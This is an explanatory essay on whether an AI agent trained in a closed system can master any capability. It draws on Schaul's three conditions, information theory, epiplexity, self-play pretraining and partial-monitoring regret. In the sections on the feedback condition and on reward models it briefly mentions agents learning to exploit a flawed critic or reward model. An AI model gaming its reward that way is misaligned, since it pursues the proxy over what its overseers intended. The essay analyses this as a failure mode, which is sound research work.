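# Can an agent trained in a closed system master any capability? The feedback, coverage and alignment conditions

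## The claim and the setting it assumes

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means learning from material the learner has produced itself, such as games it has played against itself, answers it has written and then checked, or problems it has made up. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of the models' answers. People can supply only so much of either, which raises the question of how far a system could get alone. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argued that an agent training in a closed system, one that takes in nothing from the outside world, can master any desired capability if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and aligned with the purpose of the training, its experience must be broad enough, and it must have enough capacity and computing resources.

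Schaul presented the argument at the Language Gamification workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. His position paper offers definitions and reasoning but no experiments. Later research bears on the feedback condition in particular. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that every kind of method depends on how reliable its signal of improvement is.

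### Learning by trial and error

The claim's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. A small game can introduce them. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A program that plays this game needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do at each pile size. Here the policy can be a table with ten rows, one for each pile size, giving the probabilities of taking one, two or three counters. At first all legal moves are equally probable, so the program plays at random. One game, from ten counters down to none, is an episode. At the end the program receives a reward, a number such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The program learns by making small changes to the table. The moves it made become slightly more probable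 after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. A single game is poor evidence, since bad moves often turn up in games that end well, but over thousands of games good moves lead to wins more often than bad ones. In a game this small, the program should learn to leave the opponent eight counters, and then four, because it can take whatever remains of those four after the opponent's move.

Suppose that taking one counter from the pile of ten happened to win several early games. If the program always played the move with the highest current rating in the table, it might never learn that taking two is better. It has to play low-rated moves now and then, which is called exploration.

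The program also needs an opponent, and it can play against itself. In self-play, the same table chooses the moves for both sides, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. Each game yields a winner's moves and a loser's moves to learn from. The programmer writes the rules, the starting table and the reward beforehand, and the program computes everything else without further input.

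### Closed system, agent, observer and proxy

Self-play of this sort is a simple case of what Schaul means by a closed system, which he defines as having no inputs and no outputs while it changes over time. The restriction applies once the system is running. Before that, the designers may put in whatever they like. In Schaul's own illustration, a system that searches for mathematical proofs, they put in a proof checker and a stock of theorems and conjectures; elsewhere he imagines a language agent that starts out with a range of text as broad as the internet's. After the start there are no fresh data, no labels from people and no measurements of the world. (The phrase "no outputs" cannot be meant quite literally, since somebody outside has to be able to look in. The looking must simply change nothing.)

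Other writers define "closed" differently, which causes confusion. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review, a definition that allows the system to read new data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defines a loop as closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. The counters game is not closed by that standard, because its rules determine the winner regardless of what the program's table contains. It is closed in Schaul's sense, which is the one that matters for his claim, because the rules were there from the beginning.

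The agent is the part of the system that learns and has its own inputs and outputs. Schaul insists on a clear boundary around it, because otherwise nobody could say what was being evaluated. He sorts its elements into three kinds. Fixed elements, such as code that nothing in the system can modify, stay the same. Transient elements, such as a record of the moves so far in the current game, vanish when the episode ends. Learned elements, here the probabilities in the table, change in response to feedback and account for differences in performance.

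An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance. When performance keeps rising, Schaul calls the system and the observer together an improvement process. The observer matters because a system could improve by one observer's standard but not by another's.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Schaul co-wrote, also uses an outside observer. It defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable for a given observer who cannot intervene in the system. "Novel" means that, however much the observer has seen, even less predictable products lie ahead. "Learnable" means that seeing more of the past products makes any given later product easier to predict. The paper's example is a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student of engineering, but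 not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, and perhaps not for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who might find nothing new in them. Schaul applies the term to improvement processes that keep improving without limit, as opposed to those that level off after a finite time. The counters game levels off quickly, since nothing remains to learn once the table is perfect.

The observer cannot tell the agent how well it is doing, because that feedback would be an input and the system would no longer be closed. A person who marks a model's answers good or bad for use in training is supplying data to it, however impartial the marking. Schaul's observer may stop the run when satisfied, but stopping ends the learning without guiding it.

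The agent therefore has to learn from a stand-in inside the system, which Schaul calls a proxy. A proxy may be a reward function, a loss (a number that measures error), a stored set of preferences, or a critic (a component that scores the agent's outputs). In the counters game the proxy is the reward for winning, which fits well if the observer's standard is good play. Suppose the reward were instead the number of counters collected. If both players take three counters whenever possible, the first player collects six of the ten and loses the game. An agent playing first would be rewarded for what the observer counts as a defeat, and in a closed system no message can reach the agent to correct the mistake.

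The observer cannot intervene, but Schaul allows two ways of measuring performance. One is to watch the agent inside the system. This is enough only if every task of interest comes up there during normal operation, and often some do not. Once the counters program plays well, for example, the first player always takes two from the pile of ten, so a pile of nine hardly ever occurs. An observer who wants to know how the program handles nine counters needs the other method, which Schaul calls copy-and-probe. The observer clones the agent and tests the clone on chosen tasks, while the original continues training, unaffected by the results.

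### From self-modification to Socratic learning

If the probabilities in the table drifted at random, with no reward to steer them, the system would be changing itself but not necessarily improving. Schaul calls this mere self-modification. He later uses "self-modification" for a much more ambitious design, in which an agent's actions rewrite its own internals as well as influencing what it experiences. At the extreme, such an agent could inspect and change any aspect of itself, apart from whatever its computational basis or the laws of physics keep fixed. Schaul's main claim does not require this design, but he expects it to have the highest ceiling, since an agent that can alter a part of itself can also leave that part as it was.

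He defines self-improvement as an improvement process in which the agent's own outputs influence its future learning. The self-playing counters program qualifies because each change in its policy changes the games it learns from. A program that studied a fixed library of expert games would not qualify, even if it improved for a while, because its moves would not affect what it studied next.

Recursive self-improvement is narrower because the agent's outputs must be of a kind it can also take as inputs, and some of them must return to it as inputs. The counters program doesn't qualify, since it takes a pile as input and outputs a number to remove, which the rules of the game turn into the next pile. An agent that writes a question, reads it and writes an answer does qualify. Schaul allows inputs and outputs to match only partly, as with an agent that writes code but reads ordinary language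 and records of the code's execution as well as code.

Schaul's sense of "recursive self-improvement" is weaker than the usual one. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for a system that has no fixed external anchor and modifies the criteria and machinery of improvement as well as itself. A language model that trains on its own dialogues could be recursive in Schaul's sense without coming close to meeting either definition.

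Schaul uses the term "Socratic learning" for the case where the agent's inputs and outputs are both language. The name refers to Socrates' habit of refining knowledge through questions and replies, without collecting observations. Schaul chooses language because people use it for so much of what they do, especially intellectual work, and because it can express concrete and abstract ideas in a single medium. It can also be extended from within, as when people developed formal mathematics and programming languages inside ordinary language. He thinks language may well be enough for thinking and understanding, without sight or touch, though he relies on the philosopher David Chalmers and a long line of rationalists for this rather than arguing it himself.

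Schaul then asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers, perhaps starting with Socrates and his disciples, who deliberate undisturbed for millennia. The circle may grow, but the philosophers start with what they know on the first day and never receive another fact from outside. He asks what knowledge, wisdom and works of culture they could have produced by now. To fit a setting with a single agent, he gives the circle a permanent spokesperson, whose statements the observer judges and whom the observer may also question. (Strictly, the observer would have to question a copy, because the questions would otherwise bring in information from outside.) Schaul admits that endless improvement in a closed system looks paradoxical.

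### The three conditions

Feedback gives learning its direction. Schaul requires it to be aligned with the observer and to stay aligned for as long as the process runs. Nobody can repair the feedback from outside later, so whoever sets up the system must get it right at the start. The most common failure, he writes, is a badly designed critic or reward function that the agent learns to exploit, so that the process drifts away from what the observer intended. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour, but it does not correct the feedback itself. Feedback should also be efficient. If it is too rare, too noisy or too late, the agent cannot learn from it in the time available. The counters program gets feedback only once per game, on whether it did well. That is tolerable when a game lasts a few moves, but learning would be much harder if a game lasted ten thousand.

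Coverage concerns what the agent gets to experience. A self-improving agent determines the distribution of its own training data and can narrow it without any outside check. Schaul lists collapse, drift, exploitation and overfitting among the results. To prevent them, the data must keep covering everything the observer cares about. The system usually lacks this information because the observer holds back the test tasks to check whether the agent can generalise. The designers must therefore build in a tendency to seek variety, which is a larger-scale form of exploration. Coverage is still necessary when feedback is good. Schaul points out that the agent might never come across a good answer, even if its critic would rank every good answer above every bad one.

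The condition of capacity and resources, which Schaul discusses under the heading of scale, covers the agent's memory and computation. His evidence is the record of reinforcement learning, in which fairly simple methods solved problems that had seemed out of reach, including backgammon, Go and the video game StarCraft, once researchers gave them enough experience and computing power. He adds in a footnote that learning must be efficient enough to keep benefiting from scale without levelling off. He then sets the condition aside. If computing power and memory continue to grow exponentially, their limits are "but a temporary obstacle"; if they do not, he suggests, studying the case with limited resources may still yield useful insights. That leaves feedback and coverage, which he treats as matters of what is feasible in principle.

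The whole claim is about what is possible in principle. Schaul says that he ignores what is practicable in the near term, and that nobody has yet established a recipe for meeting the conditions in language. He proposes having the agent play a great many language games, which are rule-governed exchanges that end with a score for each player. He also concedes that no method then used to train language models supplied feedback good enough for Socratic learning. Next-word prediction ties a model to real text, but success at it is a poor guide to usefulness and gives no direction beyond the data. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that keeps collecting them is not closed. Developers can train a reward model, a program that imitates these preferences, and seal it inside the system, but the agent can then exploit the reward model's errors, and the model's judgements are less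 reliable on material unlike its training data.

Whether the claim holds therefore depends largely on what its terms mean: what closure rules out if the designers may put the whole internet into the system on the first day, how informative feedback must be, how broad experience must be, and how closely a proxy must follow the observer's standard. It also depends on whether meeting all these conditions would be enough for mastery. Schaul says in his abstract that it would, but in the heading of his section on the three conditions he calls them only necessary.

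## What a system without outside input can learn

Information theory appears to prove that a closed system cannot keep improving, because the data-processing inequality limits what any amount of computation can extract from a given body of data.

The inequality concerns mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If X is the result of a fair coin toss and Y is an accurate report of it, their mutual information, I(X; Y), is one bit. If Y is unrelated to the toss, it is zero. If a third quantity, Z, is computed from Y alone, then I(X; Z) can be at most I(X; Y). For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but it cannot recover a digit if the photograph contains no information about it.

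Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof and apply it to training. Let X be whatever the learner needs to know about, D the training data and Z the trained model. There are two ways of splitting up what D and Z together reveal about X:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information the model carries about X beyond what is already in the data. Training had no access to X except through D, so this term is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; D). If a successor is trained only on data the model generates, the same argument shows that the successor cannot carry more information about X than the model does. Random numbers generated inside the system do not help, because they carry no information about anything outside it.

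AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by self-play. Its designers gave it no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that AlphaZero learned little by either of the standard theories of information, although it plays at a superhuman level. In Shannon's theory, information measures uncertainty, and the rules of chess leave none because they determine the value of every position, even if nobody knows it. In algorithmic information theory, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can produce AlphaZero's trained network, because it needs to contain only the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed for the random numbers. By this measure, the network's megabytes of parameters contain almost no information.

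The inequality is still correct. It sets a ceiling on what a learner could extract with unlimited computation, and a real learner may be far below the ceiling. Hector Zenil and two colleagues illustrate the gap in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They imagine a list of n entries, all zeros except for a single 1 at an unknown position. The whole list determines the position, but a learner may have time to inspect only b of the entries, in which case it gains on average

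log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

For a list of 1,024 entries, that is 5.5 of the 10 bits the learner needs to name the position, once it has inspected half of the entries. The list never changes, so the extra work only gives the learner access to more of what the list already contained.

### Information for a learner with limited time

In the counters game too, three lines of rules determine every possible game, and a pile of forty counters allows more than 20 billion of them. A player who cannot go through them all gains a great deal by discovering that they should leave the opponent a multiple of four. A player with unlimited time would not need this principle, so discovering it has no value under a theory that assumes unlimited time.

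Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit. Take some data X and consider every program P that can assign a probability to any possible version of the data within the limit. Each program has two costs. One is its own length in bits, |P|. The other is its expected prediction loss, the average of log₂ 1/P(X), which is the number of bits still needed to record the data for someone who has the program. (An outcome to which the program gave a probability of one in eight costs three bits.) Let P* be the program with the lowest total:

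P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures the structure a learner with this much time can extract. The prediction loss that remains under P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

A long series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every series the same probability predicts it as well as any other program. A row of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts the data better than shorter ones by enough to make up for its extra length.

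On these definitions, a fixed computation can create information. The clearest proof concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a few random bits into a long series that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. When a generator turns k random bits into n, Shannon entropy does not rise, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy for a learner limited to polynomial time rises by almost n − k bits. The result assumes that such generators exist, as modern cryptography also does. However, all of the new information is noise to the learner.

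The researchers tested for structure using cellular automata. A row of 64 cells, each on or off, changes step by step under a rule that sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules. Under rule 15 the patterns repeat, and the models soon predicted them perfectly, which indicates that the data held little information of any kind. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased, so the data had high epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can therefore produce structure worth learning, but whether it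 does depends heavily on the particular computation.

Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. A model given the moves first can work out the final position by following them, while a model given the position first has to infer how the game could have led there. Given enough computation, the second model extracted more structure from the same games.

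The theory has gaps where Schaul's argument most needs support. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows with the size of the data, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, much slower than they estimate for natural data. They also warn that epiplexity does not measure usefulness, because a model may extract much structure that is irrelevant to the tasks an observer cares about.

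### Pretraining on nothing but programs

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether structure found by computation alone helps a model predict real-world text, pictures and sound. They used two neural networks of the kind that underlies language models, both with random initial parameters. One network, the generator, writes short programs, and a computer runs each program to produce a string of bytes. The other network, the learner, has to predict each byte from the ones before it. The programming language has only eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, but it can in principle express any computable process, and every string of instructions runs without error. Programs can also use random numbers, so one program may produce many different outputs.

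Most programs in such a language are useless for teaching, so the generator needs a reward that favors the useful ones. The researchers first considered rewarding outputs that the learner predicts poorly, but a generator can get that reward by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They chose to reward learning progress instead. For each output, they compute the gradient, the direction in which the learner's parameters would have to change to predict that output better, and compare it with the direction in which the parameters have moved since the halfway point of the training so far. The reward is large when the two lie along the same line. An output that the learner has already mastered yields almost no gradient, and the gradient from random bytes has no consistent relation to what the learner has been learning. The generator therefore gets the most reward for outputs that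 extend what the learner has recently learned. The argument for this reward is partly intuitive, and the researchers chose it after comparing several candidates at small scale.

In each round, the learner trains on the outputs of new programs, altered copies of earlier successes and some old programs. The old programs keep the generator from forgetting what it has found. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the longest runs used about 34 billion bytes. The researchers then tested the learners, without further training, on text, computer code, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Prediction error fell steadily as the amount of computation used for self-play increased, following the kind of curve researchers usually see when they train models directly on natural data.

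Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs from a fixed distribution, in which instructions are picked at random until the program ends. These learners had access to the same range of programs but improved much more slowly, partly because interesting programs are rare. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that produced Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The trained generator wrote its first example of each within 512 rounds, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The later stages of self-play also helped. When the researchers trained new, small learners on programs collected over increasingly long stretches of the generator's training, both the epiplexity of the data and the learners' predictions of natural data improved.

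A third set of learners trained on strings from artificial grammars that people had designed to resemble the nested structure of language. They did better than the self-play learners on text and code, and much worse on images, music and speech. The self-play learners could also pick up new tasks, such as reversing a string or adding numbers, from examples in their input, with no change to their parameters. On addition, they got the last four binary digits right after about four examples and the first four after about eight. Neither of the other sets managed all the tasks.

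To explain why models that have never met natural data get better at predicting it, Cowsik and colleagues divide what there is to learn into two parts. Universal structure consists of regularities that many sources of data share, such as copying, recursion and hierarchy. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world. Their formula for prediction loss, in slightly simplified notation, is

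L = E + A/N^α + B/F^β + C/U^γ

where N is the size of the model, F the amount of contingent information available to it, U the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants that the data determine. Training on natural text increases F and U together. Self-play increases only U, so the last term shrinks while the term with F stays where it is. The loss therefore falls along a power curve, as it did in the experiment, but towards a higher floor than training on natural data would reach.

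The suggested formula fits the curves, but the experiment does not independently establish it. It cannot hold literally here, because there was no contingent information, which would make the term B/F^β infinite. Cowsik and colleagues treat the term as a constant that differs between kinds of data. They also found that error fell at rates comparable to those for training on natural data, and cautiously infer that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from natural data. However, error can fall at similar rates while remaining at very different levels, so this does not mean that self-play could replace natural data.

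"Zero data" also needs qualifying, because the researchers used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of a penalty that keeps the generator close to random programs. The learners trained on no natural data, and in Schaul's terms these choices are part of the set-up, so the runs were still closed. A few settings cannot encode many facts about the world, but they may have favoured the kinds of structure found in web text and DNA, so the results on images, music and speech are cleaner evidence. The comparison with random programs is fair in this respect, since the researchers tuned that method on the same two data sets.

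### Facts that have to come from the world

Cowsik and colleagues say that self-play cannot supply contingent information. This limit is the main counterexample to Schaul's claim that a closed system can master any desired capability.

Suppose two worlds differ only in the mass of some particle, which physicists' theory leaves open and nobody has measured yet. Each world contains the same closed system, with the same programs, initial data and random numbers. The two agents will pass through exactly the same states for as long as they run. If an observer asks a copy of each for the mass, both will give the same answer, so at least one will be wrong. More computation would not help, nor would a wider range of experience that the agent generates itself. The same is true of a person's unrecorded preference. If nothing in the initial data bears on which of two houses a woman would choose, the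 agent can only guess.

A defender of the claim could reply that such cases don't meet the feedback condition. Feedback that rewards only the right mass must already contain that value, so the designers have put the answer into the system themselves. This reply saves the claim but narrows "any desired capability" to capabilities for which the starting material already determines what counts as success.

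How much the loss matters depends on how many of the capabilities people want require facts of this sort. Schaul bases his trust in language on an argument about thought without senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses. He argues that such a being is possible because one can coherently conceive of it and nothing known about thought rules it out. It could prove that there are infinitely many primes, and think about itself, causes and laws, and the possible existence of other thinkers. It could even form detailed scientific hypotheses, as long as it stated them abstractly, as quantities related by certain laws.

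According to Chalmers, the pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red" or "loud" means. It arguably could not think about Barack Obama or about water as such, since those thoughts require some causal connection to the man or the substance. Above all, it would have trouble finding support for claims that could have been false. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might build a small science of them, but beyond that it could only speculate about which of its hypotheses described the actual world.

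A system that starts with text is in a much better position. People have written about Obama because of things he did, so the text gives a reader without senses an indirect link to him and a good deal of knowledge about him. Chalmers also cites studies in which models trained only on text represented colours and directions in space almost as models trained on images did. Text seems to contain much of the structure of the visible world. But Chalmers's argument is about which thoughts a being could have, whereas Schaul's claim is about what an agent could master, which often depends on knowing which of those thoughts are true.

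Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, take nearly the opposite view of what language can provide. They argue that an agent trained only to reproduce human thought inherits the errors of its time. An agent trained on the thoughts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. To move past each stage, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and observe the results. Without testing ideas against the world in this way, they write, any agent "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They want agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from measured consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or the strength of a new material.

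Both sides accept that computation can take a learner far in formal subjects. Silver and Sutton praise AlphaZero for finding new strategies in chess and Go, but they object that agents trained on closed problems with exact rewards did not go on to solve the open-ended problems of the real world. The two sides disagree about how much of science and practical life resembles the formal subjects once people have written down what they know. Silver and Sutton's history overstates how consistently discovery has depended on new observation. Johannes Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse by working for years on observations that Tycho Brahe had already made, and a closed system could make that kind of discovery. But no study of Brahe's tables would have revealed the moons of Jupiter. Nobody has measured how much of what remains to be discovered could be found in existing records and how much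 requires new instruments.

### Autonomy and closure

Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which means running with little human help, from closure, which means running without independent information. A robot laboratory that plans and carries out its own experiments may be fully autonomous, but it isn't closed, because the experiments give it new information about the world. Conversely, engineers may supervise every step of a model's training on its own text without adding any information. People who argue that AI will improve itself without human help have therefore not shown that it could do so in a closed system.

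Zenil and colleagues describe three types of training loop. In a "closed distributional" loop, a model produces examples and its successor learns to imitate them. The best possible successor is a perfect copy, so the loop cannot improve the model. In an "externally evaluated" loop, a model still produces the examples, but something independent of the model, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement, selects among them. In a "mechanism-seeking" loop, the system also builds explicit explanations, derives new consequences from them and tests those consequences.

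Li and colleagues draw a similar line between information-closed and information-open loops. They call a loop open if some signal S influences the training and carries information about X that the data D lack, so that I(X; S | D) is greater than zero. The ceiling then rises to

I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

In one example of a closed loop, a model judged whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer, and trained repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a model that set its own mathematics questions. Its accuracy peaked one round after the new material had stopped adding anything to the old.

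Li and colleagues count a signal as external as long as the model's current outputs do not determine it, even if it never changes. A fixed set of criteria or a frozen teacher model qualifies. The designers can install either before the loop starts, so a loop can be information-open in this sense and closed in Schaul's. Such a loop has a higher ceiling, but the ceiling is still fixed. The agent is always a product of the initial model, the fixed signal and some random numbers, so it can never carry more information about X than the initial model and the signal carried together. It can keep improving while it absorbs the signal's information, which may take a long time.

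This account has the same problem with proof checkers as the old argument about AlphaZero. A checker is a fixed program that applies known rules. Anyone with those rules and unlimited time could predict all its verdicts, so in Shannon's sense it adds no information to a data set that already contains the rules. It still helps real learners a great deal because their time is limited. The criterion of Li and colleagues therefore suits signals carrying information that can't be derived from known rules, but a checker's usefulness should be judged by a measure that accounts for computation, such as that of Finzi and colleagues.

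If a loop does receive data from the world, it may need surprisingly little. Zenil and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Let P be the true distribution that a model ought to match and Qₛ the model's distribution at step s, counting from zero. Each step mixes in outside data with a weight αₛ:

Qₛ₊₁ = αₛP + (1 − αₛ)Qₛ

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₛ. Suppose that the weight is 1/(s + 2), so that the outside share is a half at first, then a third, then a quarter. After t steps the fraction of the initial error that remains is

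1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

which tends to zero. The share of outside data shrinks towards nothing, but the model still converges on the truth. Now suppose that the weight is 1/(s + 2)², so that the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on. The fraction that remains is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

which tends to one half. After 99 steps the slowly shrinking weights have removed 99 per cent of the initial error. The squared weights have removed 49.5 per cent, and they will never remove more than half. In the successful schedule the weights add up to an unlimited total, whereas in the other they never add up to more than about 0.64, however long the process runs.

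The share of data from outside can shrink while the amount grows. If step s uses (s + 2)² examples in total, a share of 1/(s + 2) is s + 2 outside examples, one more than at the previous step. The model is also very simple. It leaves out the errors of real training, including model collapse, the loss of variety when models learn from their own samples. It also leaves out checkers, which can correct a system without contributing any data. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody has established how little outside information is enough for real systems.

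In a system that is closed in Schaul's sense, the share of new outside data is zero from the start. The designers could store a collection of real data and have the system mix it in at every step. By the same calculation, the model would converge on that collection, including its original errors and omissions.

### What goes in at the start

So how much closure limits a system depends on what its designers put in beforehand, which differs enormously from one system to another. For a board game, they put in the rules and the condition for winning. This is very little information, but it determines the best move in every position, so observing the world could add nothing. Capabilities that involve particular people are an exception, since the rules of chess, for example, do not determine which mistakes a given opponent tends to make.

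In Schaul's example of a proof system, the designers supply a proof checker, a stock of theorems and conjectures, and a reward for each new proof. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Schaul wrote. In principle, the system can reach anything that follows from the axioms, however many steps the proof takes. But the choice of axioms and conjectures reflects centuries of human judgement about which mathematics is worth doing. Real systems may start with much more. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by working with a proof system.

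A pretrained language model starts with a large part of what people have written down, including measured constants, maps, case histories and countless statements of what particular people like and dislike. Many of these facts are ones that a game-playing program could never discover. An agent with this start may also find connections that no reader has noticed. It cannot find anything that happened after the text was collected or that nobody recorded, and where the record is wrong throughout, the agent has no observations that could expose the mistake. A collection of text also includes no general procedure for telling a good answer from a bad one, whereas the rules of chess define winning and a formal proof can be checked line by line. The designers have to supply that procedure separately.

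## When feedback carries enough information

An agent can learn from its designers' scoring procedure only if the signals help to distinguish better options from worse ones. Schaul asks for "sufficiently informative" feedback but doesn't say how much information is sufficient. For simple repeated decisions, a branch of learning theory called partial monitoring gives an exact answer. It treats the loss from a choice separately from the feedback the learner sees. This suits a closed system, where the agent doesn't see the observer's verdict.

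*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes a game of T rounds. An adversary secretly fixes an outcome for every round before play starts, and in each round the learner picks one of a few actions. The game is defined by a loss matrix L and a signal matrix Φ. When the learner takes action a and the outcome is x, its loss is L(a, x), a number between 0 and 1, and it sees the signal Φ(a, x). The learner knows both matrices, but during play it sees only the signals, not the outcomes or its losses.

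The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight:

R = Σ L(aₜ, xₜ) − min over a of Σ L(a, xₜ)

Whether the learner can do as well as the best fixed action in the long run depends on how fast regret must grow with the number of rounds, T, when the learner plays as well as possible against the worst sequence of outcomes. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The average shortfall does not shrink to zero if regret grows in proportion to T.

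### Guessing a hidden bit

Suppose that each of T rounds has a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and that a wrong guess adds 1 to the learner's loss. In the first version of the game, guessing produces no signal, so the learner's probability qₜ of guessing 1 in round t is the same whether the bits are all 0 or all 1. Its expected loss is the sum of the qₜ if the bits are all 0, and the sum of the 1 − qₜ if they are all 1. These two sums add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A player who always guessed correctly would have no loss, so the regret grows in proportion to T, and the game is called hopeless.

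The second version adds a third action, looking, which reveals the bit but carries a penalty of c. Lattimore and Szepesvári use a game like this as a simple model of a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know".

| Action | Loss if bit is 0 | Loss if bit is 1 | Signal if bit is 0 | Signal if bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Guess 1 | 1 | 0 | none | none |
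| Look | c | c | "0" | "1" |

If the bit never changed, one look would show the learner which guess is right. The game is difficult when the bits vary and one value is only slightly more common, so that the better guess saves a small amount Δ per round on average. After k looks, the learner's estimate of the frequencies is off by about 1/√k, so it needs about 1/Δ² looks to find out which guess is better. If c is more than 1/2 and the two values are almost equally common, either guess loses about 1/2 per round, so each look loses a fixed amount more than a guess would, however small Δ is. Finding the better guess therefore adds about 1/Δ² to the total loss, while sticking with the wrong guess adds ΔT. The worst case for the learner is when these are equal, at Δ = T^(−1/3), and the regret is then about T^(2/3). Learning theorists call such a game hard.

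The third version has no separate look, but guessing 1 reveals the bit and guessing 0 does not. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, illustrate it with an orchard owner who can either taste an apple or sell it. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten, but wastes a healthy one. Selling a rotten apple causes an equal loss, and the owner learns nothing from the sale. An informative round here adds at most Δ more regret than the better action, so finding out which action is better takes about 1/Δ² rounds and adds about 1/Δ² × Δ = 1/Δ regret. This equals ΔT at Δ = 1/√T, so the regret is about √T, which makes the game easy.

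Ignoring constant factors, the regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 in the easy game, 10,000 in the hard one, and at least 500,000 in the hopeless one. The learner needs about 10,000 rounds of the easy game, or a million of the hard one, to reduce the average regret to 0.01 per round.

The easy game also describes a practical problem in using language models. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that can either send users a cheap, weak model's answer or pay for a strong model's answer, which the paper assumes is correct. The service finds out whether the weak answer was right only if it calls the strong model. It can also read each prompt before deciding, and the growth rates stay the same with this extra information.

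### The general condition

The hidden-bit games differ in whether the signals allow the learner to compare its options, and at what price. A game is globally observable if, for any two actions a and b that could turn out best, there is a function v such that

Σ v(d, Φ(d, x)) = L(a, x) − L(b, x) for every outcome x,

where the sum runs over all actions d. The function v converts signals into an estimate of the difference in loss between a and b. In the game with looking, v is −1 for the signal "0", +1 for the signal "1" and zero for everything else. This gives exactly the loss of guessing 0 minus the loss of guessing 1. The learner needs only the difference. In some easy games it can find out which action is better without ever being able to estimate how good either of them is.

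Local observability is stricter. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best at some mixture of outcomes and the best choice switches from one to the other as the mixture changes. For each pair of neighbours, the learner must be able to estimate the difference in loss using only signals from those two actions and from any actions whose losses are a mixture of theirs. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, explains that this lets the learner compare two actions using only actions that perform at least as well as they do. The learner therefore never has to take a plainly bad action just to get information.

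Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof that every game with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret | Hidden-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | Looking is free |
| Easy | Locally observable | About √T | One guess reveals the bit, or looking costs at most 1/2 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About T^(2/3) | Looking costs more than 1/2 |
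| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to T | No signal |

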